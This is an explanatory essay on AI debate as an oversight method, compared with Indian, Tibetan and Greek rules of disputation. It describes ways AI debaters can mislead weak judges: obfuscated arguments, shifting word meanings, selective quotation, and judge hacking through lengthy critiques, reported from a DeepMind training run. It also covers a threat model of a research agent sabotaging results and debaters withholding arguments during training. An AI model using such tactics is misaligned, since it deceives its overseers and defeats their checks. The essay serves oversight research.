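# Debate rules that favour truth over winning, and their use in AI oversight by debate

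## Debate as an AI oversight method and the ways it fails

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check them. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, which can be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Developers can use the verdict to check a single answer, or as a reward in training, so that the systems learn whatever behaviour wins. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of ways to give accurate feedback on work that human evaluators cannot fully assess themselves.

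A speaker can win a debate without being right. Indian and Tibetan scholars, Greek and medieval teachers, Islamic theorists of disputation and the makers of court procedure all faced this problem, and they responded with rules, penalties and duties for judges. Researchers on AI debate have been writing their own rules, seldom with reference to the older ones. Whether the older rules would help depends on what goes wrong when the debaters are AI systems.

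### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, and their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent lie.

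"AI safety via debate" bases its proposal on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper states that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

Irving and colleagues use choosing a holiday as their running example. One debater recommends Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. By then it has covered a single line of argument and left out the beaches, the season and much else. Irving and colleagues argue that one line can be enough, because each debater picks the line it expects to win. They compare this to a game of Go, where an amateur who could not assess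 any single move can still tell who the stronger player was by counting the score at the end. For the same reason, a debater who drops Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii should lose, since it has conceded that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

A small experiment gave the idea some support. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the programs revealed. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. Much of that gain depended on a rule that the lying program had to name its false digit at the start and keep to it. Without the rule, the honest program won 74.4% of the time. With four pixels, it won 59.7% of the time without the rule and 85.2% with it. However, neither program could lie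 about the pixels, and few real disputes have evidence that reliable.

### Why the theory assumes unlimited computing power

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question ("polynomial time"). Working alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class that complexity theorists call P. If an AI system may hand it a solution to check, it can settle the class NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to verify. An opponent adds a further step. The judge now accepts a claim *q* if there is a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*:

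∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here *H* is the judge's check. Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. She must also state the count for each half of that range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to one that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge's only other task is to test whether it is prime.

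Debate saves the judge an enormous amount of work, but Bob still has to know the true counts to say which half is false. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding them takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* bits, which is about a thousand steps for 20 bits and about 10³⁰ for 200. The theorem ignores this work because it assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this assumption too strong in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano explained that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only the conclusions that this debater has enough power to verify.

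### Consultancy, completeness and soundness

To test whether the second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* introduced in 2023 (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues). In consultancy, a single expert argues for one of two answers, assigned at random so that it is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. They intended it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that score well. If the raters cannot tell true answers from merely plausible ones, the model learns to give answers that sound right. With human experts, judges were 84% accurate in debates and 74% accurate in consultancies; with GPT-4 as the expert, accuracy did not differ between the two.

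Consultancy resembles everyday use of AI more than debate does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge of a consultancy. As a benchmark, consultancy is probably too easy to beat because the consultant is wrong so often, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes. That paper also tests "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses its own answer, and found that the consultant was equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a stricter comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge sees a case for each answer but the two sides don't respond to each other. The original version is still used. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges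 were no more accurate after a consultancy (48.75%) than before it (51.25%).

Some newer experiments no longer assign sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer gives its own answer, and a critic assesses it and may agree.

A debate protocol should be complete and sound, two terms from the theory of proofs. It is complete if a debater with a true claim can successfully defend it, and sound if a debater facing a false claim can refute it. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, since a judge could accept every claim to get completeness or reject every claim to get soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that refuting a false claim should take computation comparable to what the dishonest debater uses, a condition that obfuscated arguments violate.

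### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument has a fatal error that neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem using the factors of a large number, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a version that uses ranges and is easy to quantify.

In one example, a proposer falsely claims that a large number *N* is prime, when it is the product of two different secret primes. The smaller prime must be below the square root of *N*, so the proposer divides the numbers from 2 up to that root into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate sub-claim that each range contains no factor of *N*. Of these sub-claims, 999 are true. The critic knows that one is false, because fast tests can show that a number is composite without revealing a factor, but neither the critic nor the proposer knows which one. A critic who could always name the false range could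 divide it into 1,000 smaller ranges and repeat the process until only the factor remained. For RSA-2048, a published challenge number of 617 digits, this would take about 103 correct answers in a row. Anyone who could do this could break the encryption that relies on such numbers.

The only remaining option is to check a range at random, which finds the false sub-claim once in 1,000 tries. Otherwise, the sub-claim checked is true and the false argument survives. Checking more ranges raises the chance of finding the false sub-claim only in proportion, so an even chance requires checking 500 different ranges. Each range is also far too wide to search, so the debaters have to divide it again, and after a second random choice the chance of finding the error is one in a million.

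Now suppose that the proposer is honest, the conclusion is true and all 1,000 sub-claims are correct. A dishonest critic says that one of them must be wrong but that it cannot tell which. Checking one sub-claim at random finds no error here, and would find none 99.9% of the time if a single sub-claim were wrong, so the judge sees almost the same debate in both cases. A rule that the critic loses unless it can point to an error lets the false argument through, so the protocol is not sound. If a general suspicion is enough for the critic to win, the honest argument fails too and the protocol is not complete.

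A judge can sometimes check even a large argument by sampling it. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 100 of its 1,000 sub-claims are false, ten random checks would expose a false conclusion about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument that is either small enough to search or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. They think many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

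They also warn that the factoring case is only an illustration. An honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a primality proof are much easier to find than factors, so that failing to find an error is evidence that there is none. Their concern came from debates between people, in which they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a more everyday example, in which a programmer submits a change that puts all the logic of a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer cannot say where, and the programmer may not know either. Their protocol asks the critic for probabilities instead of the location of an error. In a comment on it, Barnes wrote that the result should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation remains a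 problem in practice.

### Shifting meanings

A debater can also escape refutation by changing what a word means. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described this pattern in *Writeup* in early 2020. The debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has one reading that is true and does not imply Y, and another that would imply Y but is false. If the opponent attacks X, the debater retreats to the true reading, and if the opponent attacks the inference, the debater switches to the reading that implies Y.

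For example, suppose a proposer claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It offers two sub-claims, that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and that two lie between 5 and 10. Both are true if "between" includes the end points, but then the argument counts 5 twice. If the second range starts just above 5, no prime is counted twice, but the second sub-claim is false. In one of the physics debates, the ambiguous term was the "displacement" of a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside. It could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together, and the argument for the false conclusion relied on both meanings.

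The critic could settle the primes example with one clarifying question. Ambiguity becomes dangerous when a precise definition takes more text than the judge will read. The judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters per argument will also be ambiguous.

### Persuasive deception and judge hacking

Persuasive deception relies on the judge's mistakes, whereas obfuscated arguments can defeat a judge who makes none. A deceptive debater uses presentation, selection or bluff to win the judge over to a false answer, even though someone could expose it. The reading experiments by Michael and colleagues show how easily this can happen. Their judges had to answer a question about a story they could not read, and relied on short quotations that the experts selected, on average at most 1.8% of the text in each round. If a character vows to stay on a planet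 but leaves two pages later, an expert arguing that the character stayed can quote the vow accurately and omit the departure. In a consultancy, the expert has no opponent to supply the missing passage, and Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of judges' errors in human consultancies to experts who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage, but has to notice it first, and the judge has to give it enough weight.

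*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) focuses mainly on the judge's role and describes debate as an amplifier. Judges who correct a bias once somebody reveals it may reach better answers than they could alone. But judges who like to hear their bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. Debate might therefore work only above some threshold of judging ability, though the paper presents this as just an intuition.

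Training or selection can turn such weaknesses into judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors without having to plan it. Two judges might each be wrong in one debate out of ten. The first makes random errors, which roughly cancel out over many debates. The second accepts any false answer that comes with a speech of more than 300 words, which at first happens in one debate in ten. Training rewards those speeches, so they become common and the second judge's error rate rises.

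Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw something similar at Google DeepMind. They trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the criticisms grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The zero-sum reward did not prevent this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless some measure restricts the players.

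### What the 2025 safety case sketch requires

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out what else would have to hold before a developer could rely on debate. It uses the form of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this setting, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger the paper examines is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results.

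Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest. According to UK AISI's summary, it can reward the right behaviour only in combination with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Exploration guarantees are evidence that the debaters have not avoided winning strategies during training to stop training from reinforcing them. If a debater holds back a strong counterargument, the judge cannot tell from the transcript, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to obtain robust guarantees. Good human input means that the judgements behind the reward favour correct answers reliably enough, without large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the most challenging parts.

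Even if all these conditions hold, the argument only limits how often the agent is wrong. If at most 1% of its actions are bad and it takes 1,000 actions between resets, the developers should expect up to ten bad ones. The sketch assumes the worst about every error, so ten bad actions must not be enough for sabotage. It therefore requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few errors cannot do great damage. It also requires continued training during use to keep the error rate from rising. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

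They also found that fixing one failure can leave another in place. The protocol they favour against obfuscated arguments does not stop a debater from defining the same term differently in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim may not notice. Cross-examination addresses this by letting one debater's questions commit the other to a meaning. They hope future protocols will combine it with the protocol they favour. To deal with the judge's own errors, they suggest a rule letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

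A rule can also forbid exactly the right thing and still achieve nothing. "Assert no false sub-claim" forbids what goes wrong in the example of the 1,000 ranges, but neither the critic nor the judge can tell when the proposer has broken it. The rule against switching from Alaska to Hawaii is much easier to enforce, because the switch appears in the transcript and the debater who makes it loses, but it does not stop a debater from keeping the word and changing its meaning. To assess any rule, whether from a medieval disputation or a training run, one therefore has to ask what it forbids, who detects a breach, what the penalty is, and which failure it addresses.

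## Faults that lose the contest in Indian and Tibetan debate

Indian logicians worked out detailed answers to all four questions. Nyāya, a Hindu school of philosophy concerned with logic and the sources of knowledge, listed 22 faults that could make a debater lose. Such a fault is called a *nigrahasthāna*, Sanskrit for "ground of defeat". The list closes the school's founding text, the Nyāya-sūtra, a collection of aphorisms that tradition ascribes to the sage Gautama. Scholars have proposed dates for the text from the time of the Buddha to about AD 600, according to the introduction to Jha's translation, *Gautama's Nyayasutras*. *Qualities of a Good Debater in the Ancient Indian Argumentation Theory* (Sudo, 2021) dates it to the first or second century.

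The aphorisms are too short to understand on their own, and most of the examples come from a commentary by Vātsyāyana, whom Sudo dates to about the fourth century. Many of the examples concern whether sound is eternal, which mattered because Hindu schools disagreed about whether the words of the Vedas, their scriptures, had always existed.

### Three kinds of debate

In *vāda*, or discussion, two people take opposite sides of a question to find out the truth. They may use only evidence and reasoning, and they set out each argument in five steps: a thesis, a reason, a rule with an example, the application of the rule to the case, and the conclusion. For instance, sound is not eternal, because it is produced; whatever is produced is not eternal, like a pot; sound is produced; so sound is not eternal. The proper partners for a debater are their teacher, pupils, fellow students and other learned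 people who wish them well and feel no envy. A learner can ask questions without putting forward a rival theory.

*Jalpa*, or disputation, is a contest for victory. The debaters still argue in five steps, but they may also use quibbles, rejoinders and the grounds of defeat. To quibble (*chala*) is to attack a meaning the speaker did not intend. In Vātsyāyana's stock example, someone remarks that a boy has a *nava* blanket, meaning a new one. *Nava* also means "nine", so the opponent objects that the boy has only one blanket.

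A rejoinder (*jāti*) answers an argument by pointing only to a likeness or difference. One debater argues that the soul can move because, like a clod of earth, it is a substance with qualities that produce motion. The other replies that the soul pervades everything, as space does, and space does not move. Nyāya philosophers answer that likeness alone proves nothing, and that a good reason names a property that never occurs without the property in the conclusion. Jha calls these rejoinders "futile". Prets (2003), in *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder*, disagrees, at least for the early period, and argues that debaters needed them to test whether a reason supported its conclusion.

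Keating (2021) explains in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* that a debater in jalpa can try to win by forcing the opponent into one of the grounds of defeat, or by committing one and hoping that nobody notices.

*Vitaṇḍā*, or wrangling, is jalpa in which one party attacks the other's thesis without defending one of their own. Nyāya commentators thought that such a debater does hold a view but doesn't try to prove it separately, expecting it to be established once the opponent's is refuted.

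The Nyāya-sūtra defends the two hostile kinds of debate on the ground that they protect the search for truth, as a hedge of thorny branches protects sprouting seeds. Vātsyāyana added that only people who had not yet reached true knowledge should use them, and only to defend that knowledge, not for wealth, honour or fame. He also held that a trick could not prove a thesis and could at most ward off attacks on one that the debater had supported by proper means.

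In a passage that Sudo translates, Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a Nyāya philosopher who lived in Kashmir in about the ninth century, described an emergency. A respected teacher is instructing pupils in a hermitage when a conceited stranger arrives, laughs at the science of logic and confuses them. The teacher cannot remember the proper proof. If the stranger leaves undefeated, the pupils will say that their teacher lost, and other people will stop following the right path. Jayanta concluded that the teacher should silence the man, by a trick if necessary.

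This defence assumes that the teacher is right. A stranger equally sure of his own doctrine could use it too, and an audience that saw only the tricks could not tell which of the two was protecting the truth.

An older medical treatise, the Carakasaṃhitā, shows how far hostile debate could go. Sasaki (2020), in *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, quotes its advice for a physician who faces a weak opponent before an ignorant audience that is friendly or neutral. The physician should use long sentences full of garbled scripture, ridicule the opponent repeatedly, give him no chance to speak and tell him to study for another year. Sasaki also found the thorns in an early Buddhist debate manual that survives only in Chinese. There they surround mango trees. The writer offers the manual itself as a hedge for the Buddha's teaching, because it was written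 to help people recognise deceptive arguments.

### The 22 grounds of defeat

Six of the grounds concern changes or contradictions in a debater's own position. Suppose someone argues that sound is not eternal because the senses perceive it, like a pot. The opponent replies that the senses also perceive universals, such as the nature that all pots share, and that these are eternal. The first debater can now lose in several ways:

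- He admits that in that case the pot may be eternal too, which destroys his own example.
- He argues instead that sound, like the pot, is not all-pervading, which is a different thesis and no proof of the first.
- He retracts, asking who ever said that sound was not eternal.
- He adds a qualification to his reason after the opponent has refuted the unqualified version.

The remaining two faults are giving a reason that contradicts the thesis and dropping a doctrine on which one has based the debate. For example, a follower of the rival Sāṅkhya school who begins from the doctrine that nothing new ever comes into existence cannot later explain change as one property ceasing and another arising. Under these rules, a debater can lose for honest correction as well as for evasion, since a true argument may need a qualification.

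Irrelevance and evasion are two more faults. In Vātsyāyana's example of irrelevance, a debater starts to prove that sound is eternal, realises that his reason is weak and switches to discussing the grammar of the word for "reason". In his example of evasion, a debater says he has urgent business and promises to continue afterwards.

Four grounds concern speech that the listeners cannot follow. They include uttering meaningless strings of letters, saying unconnected sentences ("Ten pomegranates, six cakes"), and giving the five steps in the wrong order. A later commentator counts it as meaningless speech to argue in a Dravidian language before an opponent who knows none.

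The fourth fault, unintelligibility, has a more exact test. A speaker commits it if he has made a statement three times and neither the opponent nor the audience understands it. Vātsyāyana mentions words with double meanings, unusual words and overly fast speech, and he assumes that the speaker is deliberately hiding a weak argument. Because the audience must also fail to understand, an opponent cannot win by pretending not to understand. If the audience understands but the opponent cannot restate the point after hearing it three times, the opponent loses instead. Vātsyāyana's reason is that nobody can refute a position without first restating it.

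Three grounds for defeat concern saying too little or too much. The first is leaving out one of the five steps, and the second is giving a second reason or example where one is enough. Vātsyāyana applied the rule against excess only when debaters were required to say no more than they needed. The third is repetition, which includes using the same words twice, putting the same idea in new words and spelling out what one has already implied. Restating something for a purpose, as the conclusion restates the thesis, does not count.

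Besides failing to restate the opponent's point, a debater can lose by not comprehending it, by having no answer to it, or by answering only that the opponent's argument has the same fault. Nyāya writers took that last reply as an admission, since the debater has left the original charge standing. The Nyāya-sūtra illustrates it with a debate in six moves:

1. The first debater argues that sound is not eternal, because it results from effort, like a pot.
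2. The second calls this inconclusive, because effort can also reveal something that already existed.
3. The first replies that this objection is inconclusive too.
4. The second says the same of the reply.
5. The first points out that the second has now admitted the fault in his own objection.
6. The second answers that the first had already done so in the third move.

Nobody has proved anything, but Vātsyāyana thought that the first debater could have won at the third move with an actual argument, namely that if effort only revealed sound, something must have hidden it beforehand, and nothing that hid it can be found. Prets cautions that no record of a real debate survives from this early period, so how debaters applied the rules is partly guesswork.

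Two of the grounds of defeat are failing to point out a fault in the opponent's case ("overlooking the censurable") and alleging a ground of defeat where there is none ("censuring the un-censurable"). The last ground is giving a fallacious reason, of which the Nyāya-sūtra lists five types. The simplest is the inconclusive reason, such as arguing that sound is eternal because it is intangible, when thoughts are also intangible but do not last.

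### Who enforced the rules

Most of these faults did not end a vāda. Vātsyāyana allowed debaters in vāda to raise only some of them, and named contradiction, incompleteness and excess. According to a note in Jha's translation, the eleventh-century Nyāya philosopher Udayana sorted the whole list into four groups. Six faults cannot arise in vāda, seven may arise but the other party should let them pass, and seven are worth raising. The remaining two, fallacious reasons and false accusations, end the discussion.

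Jayanta justified this leniency by arguing that being briefly lost for words does not show that a debater's thesis is false, so the opponent should not claim victory. According to Keating, Jayanta still wanted debaters to point out accidental errors in the argument, because otherwise the conclusion would lack full support. Debaters in vāda are usually expected to repair a slip before going on, rather than use it to win as they could in jalpa.

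In hostile debates, somebody other than the two debaters had to watch for faults. A debater who missed his opponent's fault committed a fault himself, but the opponent could not accuse him of it without exposing his own mistake. Vātsyāyana therefore left it to the audience to point out the missed fault, once somebody had asked it "Who is defeated?"

Sudo traces how this audience turned into a panel of judges. In about the fifth century, the commentator Uddyotakara wanted judges for debates over profit, honour and fame, but not for those between a teacher and a pupil. In the twelfth century, Varadarāja asked for an odd number of judges, with at least three. Both debaters had to accept the judges, who had to know both sides' doctrines, be free of passion and hatred, and be able to understand, remember and explain what other people said. Udayana gave the judges five duties: settling the form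 of the debate, fixing the order of the speakers, assessing merits and faults, telling the loser that he had lost, and explaining the result to the public. A president, who could be a king, oversaw them, and Varadarāja added a clerk.

Writers differed on who was fit to judge. Madhva, a theologian born in the thirteenth century, also wanted judges free of passion and hatred, but he required them to be devotees of the god Vishnu. He reasoned that all virtuous people are. A Buddhist debater is unlikely to have considered such judges impartial.

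### Dharmakīrti's objection

Some Buddhist philosophers rejected any use of tricks in debate. The seventh-century philosopher Dharmakīrti did so in the *Vādanyāya*, a treatise on debate. In the passage that Sasaki translates, he says that good people argue in order to help others. They do not boast, talk nonsense or humiliate an opponent, and they do not write manuals that teach others to do so. He concludes that there is no reasonable form of debate for people who merely want to win.

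Dharmakīrti also rejected the defence that tricks protect the truth, replying that by the same argument one could protect it with fingernails, slaps, weapons or fire. He held that the proper way to protect the truth is to state a sound proof and refute unsound ones, because tormenting an opponent does not prove it. His debates still have winners. The party who proposes a thesis wins by making the truth known, and the opponent wins by showing a real fault and so removing a false belief.

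This answers the argument from thorns only in part. Dharmakīrti wrote that even if the opponent fails to understand the proof, bystanders should not come away with a mistaken idea. But Jayanta's teacher has forgotten the proof, and under Dharmakīrti's rules he has nothing to say to his pupils.

Dharmakīrti then reduced the 22 grounds to one fault for each side and rejected the rest. The term for the proposer's fault, *asādhanāṅgavacana*, can mean leaving out part of the proof or adding something that is not part of it. The term for the opponent's fault, *adoṣodbhāvana*, can mean missing a real fault or alleging one that does not exist. Sasaki warns that a side that commits its fault does not necessarily lose. Dharmakīrti's definition of winning suggests why. If the proposer offers a bad proof and the opponent fails to see what is wrong with it, neither has done what is required to win.

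Dharmakīrti objected that the longer list did not need a separate fault for retracting one's thesis after a counterexample. He argued that the debater has already lost by then, because the counterexample shows that his reason proves nothing. Jha reports the Nyāya reply, from a later commentary, that the debater retracts to escape this defeat before the opponent has made it plain to him. Jayanta thought there was little to dispute. According to *Indian Logic Part 03*, he held that Dharmakīrti's two faults, properly understood, are the same two on which Nyāya had always based its list: misunderstanding and failure to understand. The 22 faults on that list were examples, not a complete set.

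The long list still has an advantage for judges. A judge must understand a proof to decide whether a statement is part of it, but one who cannot follow the proof may still notice that a debater has changed the thesis, left an objection unanswered or made the same point twice.

### Tibetan monastic debate

Buddhist debate spread from India to Tibet, China, Korea and Japan, where, as Sudo notes, it has mainly served education and religion. It is still a regular part of the curriculum in many Tibetan monasteries. One monk, the defender, sits and defends a thesis. Another, the challenger, stands in front of him and asks questions, clapping his hands as he finishes each one. The challenger is not committed to anything he says. He draws consequences from what the defender has accepted and may argue from premises he thinks are false. This makes him like the attacker in vitaṇḍā, although both monks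 are there to learn.

The challenger typically says that a thing is P because it is R. The defender can accept the conclusion, deny that the thing is R, or deny what Tibetan logicians call the pervasion, the rule that whatever is R is also P. He may also ask "Why?" if the challenger has given no reason, but he may not make a speech. Since the conclusion follows from the reason and the pervasion together, a defender who rejects the conclusion must say which of the two he denies, and the challenger then argues for that one in the same way.

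A standard exercise for beginners starts with a defender who holds that every colour is red. The challenger says that the colour of a white conch shell must then be red, because it is a colour. The defender cannot deny the pervasion, that every colour is red, because it is his own thesis. If he denies that the conch's colour is a colour, the challenger answers that it is one because it is white. If he accepts that the conch's colour is red, the challenger says that it is not red, because it is white. The defender can still deny that whatever is white is not red, and the challenger replies that nothing is both white and red. The defender must then deny something obvious or give up his thesis.

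When a defender contradicts himself, the challenger may shout *tsha* to mark the mistake. He can also announce the "three circles" (*'khor gsum*), which means that the defender has accepted the reason, the pervasion and the opposite of the conclusion that follows from them. Onlookers sometimes join in. In theory a witness decides the outcome, but in practice there is often no formal verdict, and listeners judge for themselves. The speed and noise can push even a defender with a true thesis into contradicting himself.

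### How far the rules fit AI debate

None of these writers had machines in mind, so any lesson for AI debate is an inference from their rules. Jayanta could ask the parties in a vāda to care about the truth, but AI debaters rewarded for winning are in the position of the parties in jalpa, where a fault that nobody notices goes unpunished. Any ground of defeat can therefore influence their behaviour only to the extent that the judge can detect it.

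A weak judge could probably enforce the rules against changing the thesis, repeating a point and answering an objection only with a counter-accusation, because these faults are visible in the transcript. The rules against repetition and excess would also reduce padding. In the early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won by writing more. Penalising the critic for every surplus point would remove that incentive, but a judge who is impressed by long texts may not recognise which points are surplus. A word limit can be enforced without deciding which points are surplus.

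The rule against excess can also exclude useful evidence. Barnes and Christiano argued that a judge can trust a large argument that would be wrong only if it had many separate flaws. Ten independent measurements of the same quantity make an argument of this kind, but a rule that one reason is enough would exclude nine of them. Vātsyāyana's condition helps here because it lets debaters argue without the restriction when the question calls for it.

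The test for unintelligibility is harder to transfer. Varadarāja's judges knew the doctrines of both sides, so if they failed to understand a statement after three attempts, the speaker was probably to blame. In AI debate the judge is weaker than the debaters by design, and a statement the judge can't understand may be evasive or merely difficult. An honest debater with a true but advanced argument could lose under this test, which would make the protocol less complete. The judge can't rely on the opponent to say whether a statement is intelligible, because the opponent gains by claiming to be confused. An obfuscated argument can also pass the test easily, because it can rest on claims that anyone can understand, such as the claim that a number has no factor between two given limits.

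Like the attacker in vitaṇḍā, a critic that attacks a proposer's answer without defending one of its own has little to lose by bluffing. Under the rule against false accusation, a critic that invents an error in a proof loses if the judge can check the step in question, so bluffing is no longer worthwhile.

The rule stops working when nobody can check the accusation. In the false primality proof with its 1,000 ranges, an honest critic that names a range at random makes a false accusation 999 times out of 1,000, and one that names none has overlooked a fault. Under the Nyāya list, the critic loses almost every time and the false argument stands. Under Dharmakīrti's definition, the proposer would not win either, because it has not made the truth known. However, a judge who cannot distinguish this argument from a true one would have to declare a draw whether the argument was true or false.

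The Tibetan replies work well against shifting meanings. In the earlier example of the primes up to 10, the two ranges meet at 5. A challenger could ask whether 5 lies in the first range and then whether it lies in the second. A proposer that may only accept or deny must either openly count 5 twice or give up one of its sub-claims.

Moving premise by premise does not help with the 1,000 ranges. The defender accepts all 1,000 sub-claims, and if the challenger picks the wrong one to question, every further question concerns a true sub-claim. In the Tibetan form, the challenger can also win by exposing a contradiction without locating the false premise. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime, and a defender who accepts such a test along with all the sub-claims has contradicted itself. This requires the challenger to have a separate proof that the judge can follow. Without one, the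 defender can keep accepting plausible premises and never contradict itself.

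## The answerer's duties in Greek and medieval disputation

In ancient Greece, as in Tibetan monasteries, one party to a debate asked questions and the other answered them. Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook of argument from the fourth century BC, describes both roles. The answerer upholds a thesis, while the questioner asks yes-or-no questions and tries to build an argument against the thesis out of the answers. "What is man?" is not a proper question, but the questioner may suggest a definition and ask whether the answerer accepts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, an audience might judge between the two, and they could agree to debate a thesis that both knew to be false.

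If the questioner leads the answerer to an absurd conclusion, a good answerer makes it appear that the thesis is to blame and not the person defending it. Aristotle treated adopting a wrong thesis and defending a thesis badly as separate mistakes. An answerer can therefore defend a wrong thesis perfectly, so an audience that judges only the defence learns little about the thesis.

The answerer's duties also depend on why people are debating. Aristotle wrote that a learner should always say what he thinks, whereas in a competition the questioner tries to appear to make progress and the answerer tries to appear unaffected. Nobody had yet formulated rules about what the answerer should aim at when people examine a question together, and Aristotle tries to supply them in much of the eighth book of *Topics*.

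### Clear questions and general claims

An answerer who finds a question unclear may say "I do not understand". If he understands it but sees that it has several senses, he answers plainly when the answer is the same in all of them. When the answer is yes in one sense and no in another, he must explain which is which. Aristotle wanted him to do this at once, because if he drew the distinction only later, it would be unclear whether he had seen the ambiguity from the start. If he missed the ambiguity and the questioner then uses a sense he did not have in mind, he may still object and say which sense he meant.

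A questioner who wants the answerer to grant a general claim has to begin with particular cases. If the claim is that all swans are white, he must list some white swans before he can fairly demand an exception. Aristotle also limited what counts as an exception. The answerer may not cite the case under dispute, unless it is the only one of its kind, as two is the only even prime. Nor may he cite something that merely shares a name. For example, some people objected to the claim that nobody can have a foot other than his own by saying that a cook may have one.

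When the answerer raises a sound objection, the questioner withdraws the part of the claim that it affects and puts the rest forward again. For example, the questioner claims that anyone who has lost their knowledge of a thing has forgotten it. The answerer objects that if the thing has changed, the person has lost the knowledge without forgetting anything. The questioner then limits the claim to things that have stayed the same.

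An answerer who refuses to grant the general claim when he has no exception to offer shows what Aristotle called ill-temper. An argument against the claim justifies refusal less well than an exception does. Zeno's argument that motion is impossible, for example, is hard to refute, but that is no reason to stop saying that things move.

This rule can require the answerer to grant something false. For example, a Greek who had never seen a black swan would have had to concede that all swans are white.

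### Spoiling a common task

Aristotle held that anyone who hinders a shared task is a bad partner, and he applied this to debate. A questioner is a bad partner if he asks contentious questions, as is an answerer who refuses to grant the obvious or to understand the question. The only penalty Aristotle mentions is a bad reputation. The charge assumes that the two have a common aim, and he accepted that people who merely compete have none, because they cannot both win. AI debaters with a zero-sum reward are in the same position, so the charge would matter to them only if it made them lose the debate, as a ground of defeat did in India.

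Because the outcome depends on both parties, Aristotle judged the argument separately from the person making it. A questioner may offer a poor argument because the answerer has refused every step of a better one, and in that case the questioner may have argued as well as anyone could. A judge who looks only at the finished argument would blame the questioner when the answerer was at fault.

Aristotle described four ways to stop an argument, but he counted only one as a solution. The answerer must refute the point on which the false conclusion depends. In his example, the premises are that whoever sits is writing and that Socrates is sitting, and the conclusion is that Socrates is writing. If Socrates is in fact standing, an answerer who points this out has found a falsehood but has not solved the argument, because it would still lead to a false conclusion about someone who was sitting but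 not writing. To solve it, he has to attack the premise that whoever sits is writing.

The other three ways only hinder the questioner. An answerer can raise an objection that this particular questioner cannot get past, or object that the questions as asked do not yield the conclusion. The worst way is to raise an objection that would take longer to answer than the time left for the discussion.

Questioners can waste time too. Aristotle considered someone who keeps asking about one thing a bad inquirer, because that person is either repeating the same question or asking a great many, and real reasoning needs only a few premises. He also thought it a fault to use a long chain of steps where a short one would do, since the length hides what the argument rests on.

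### Thirteen false refutations

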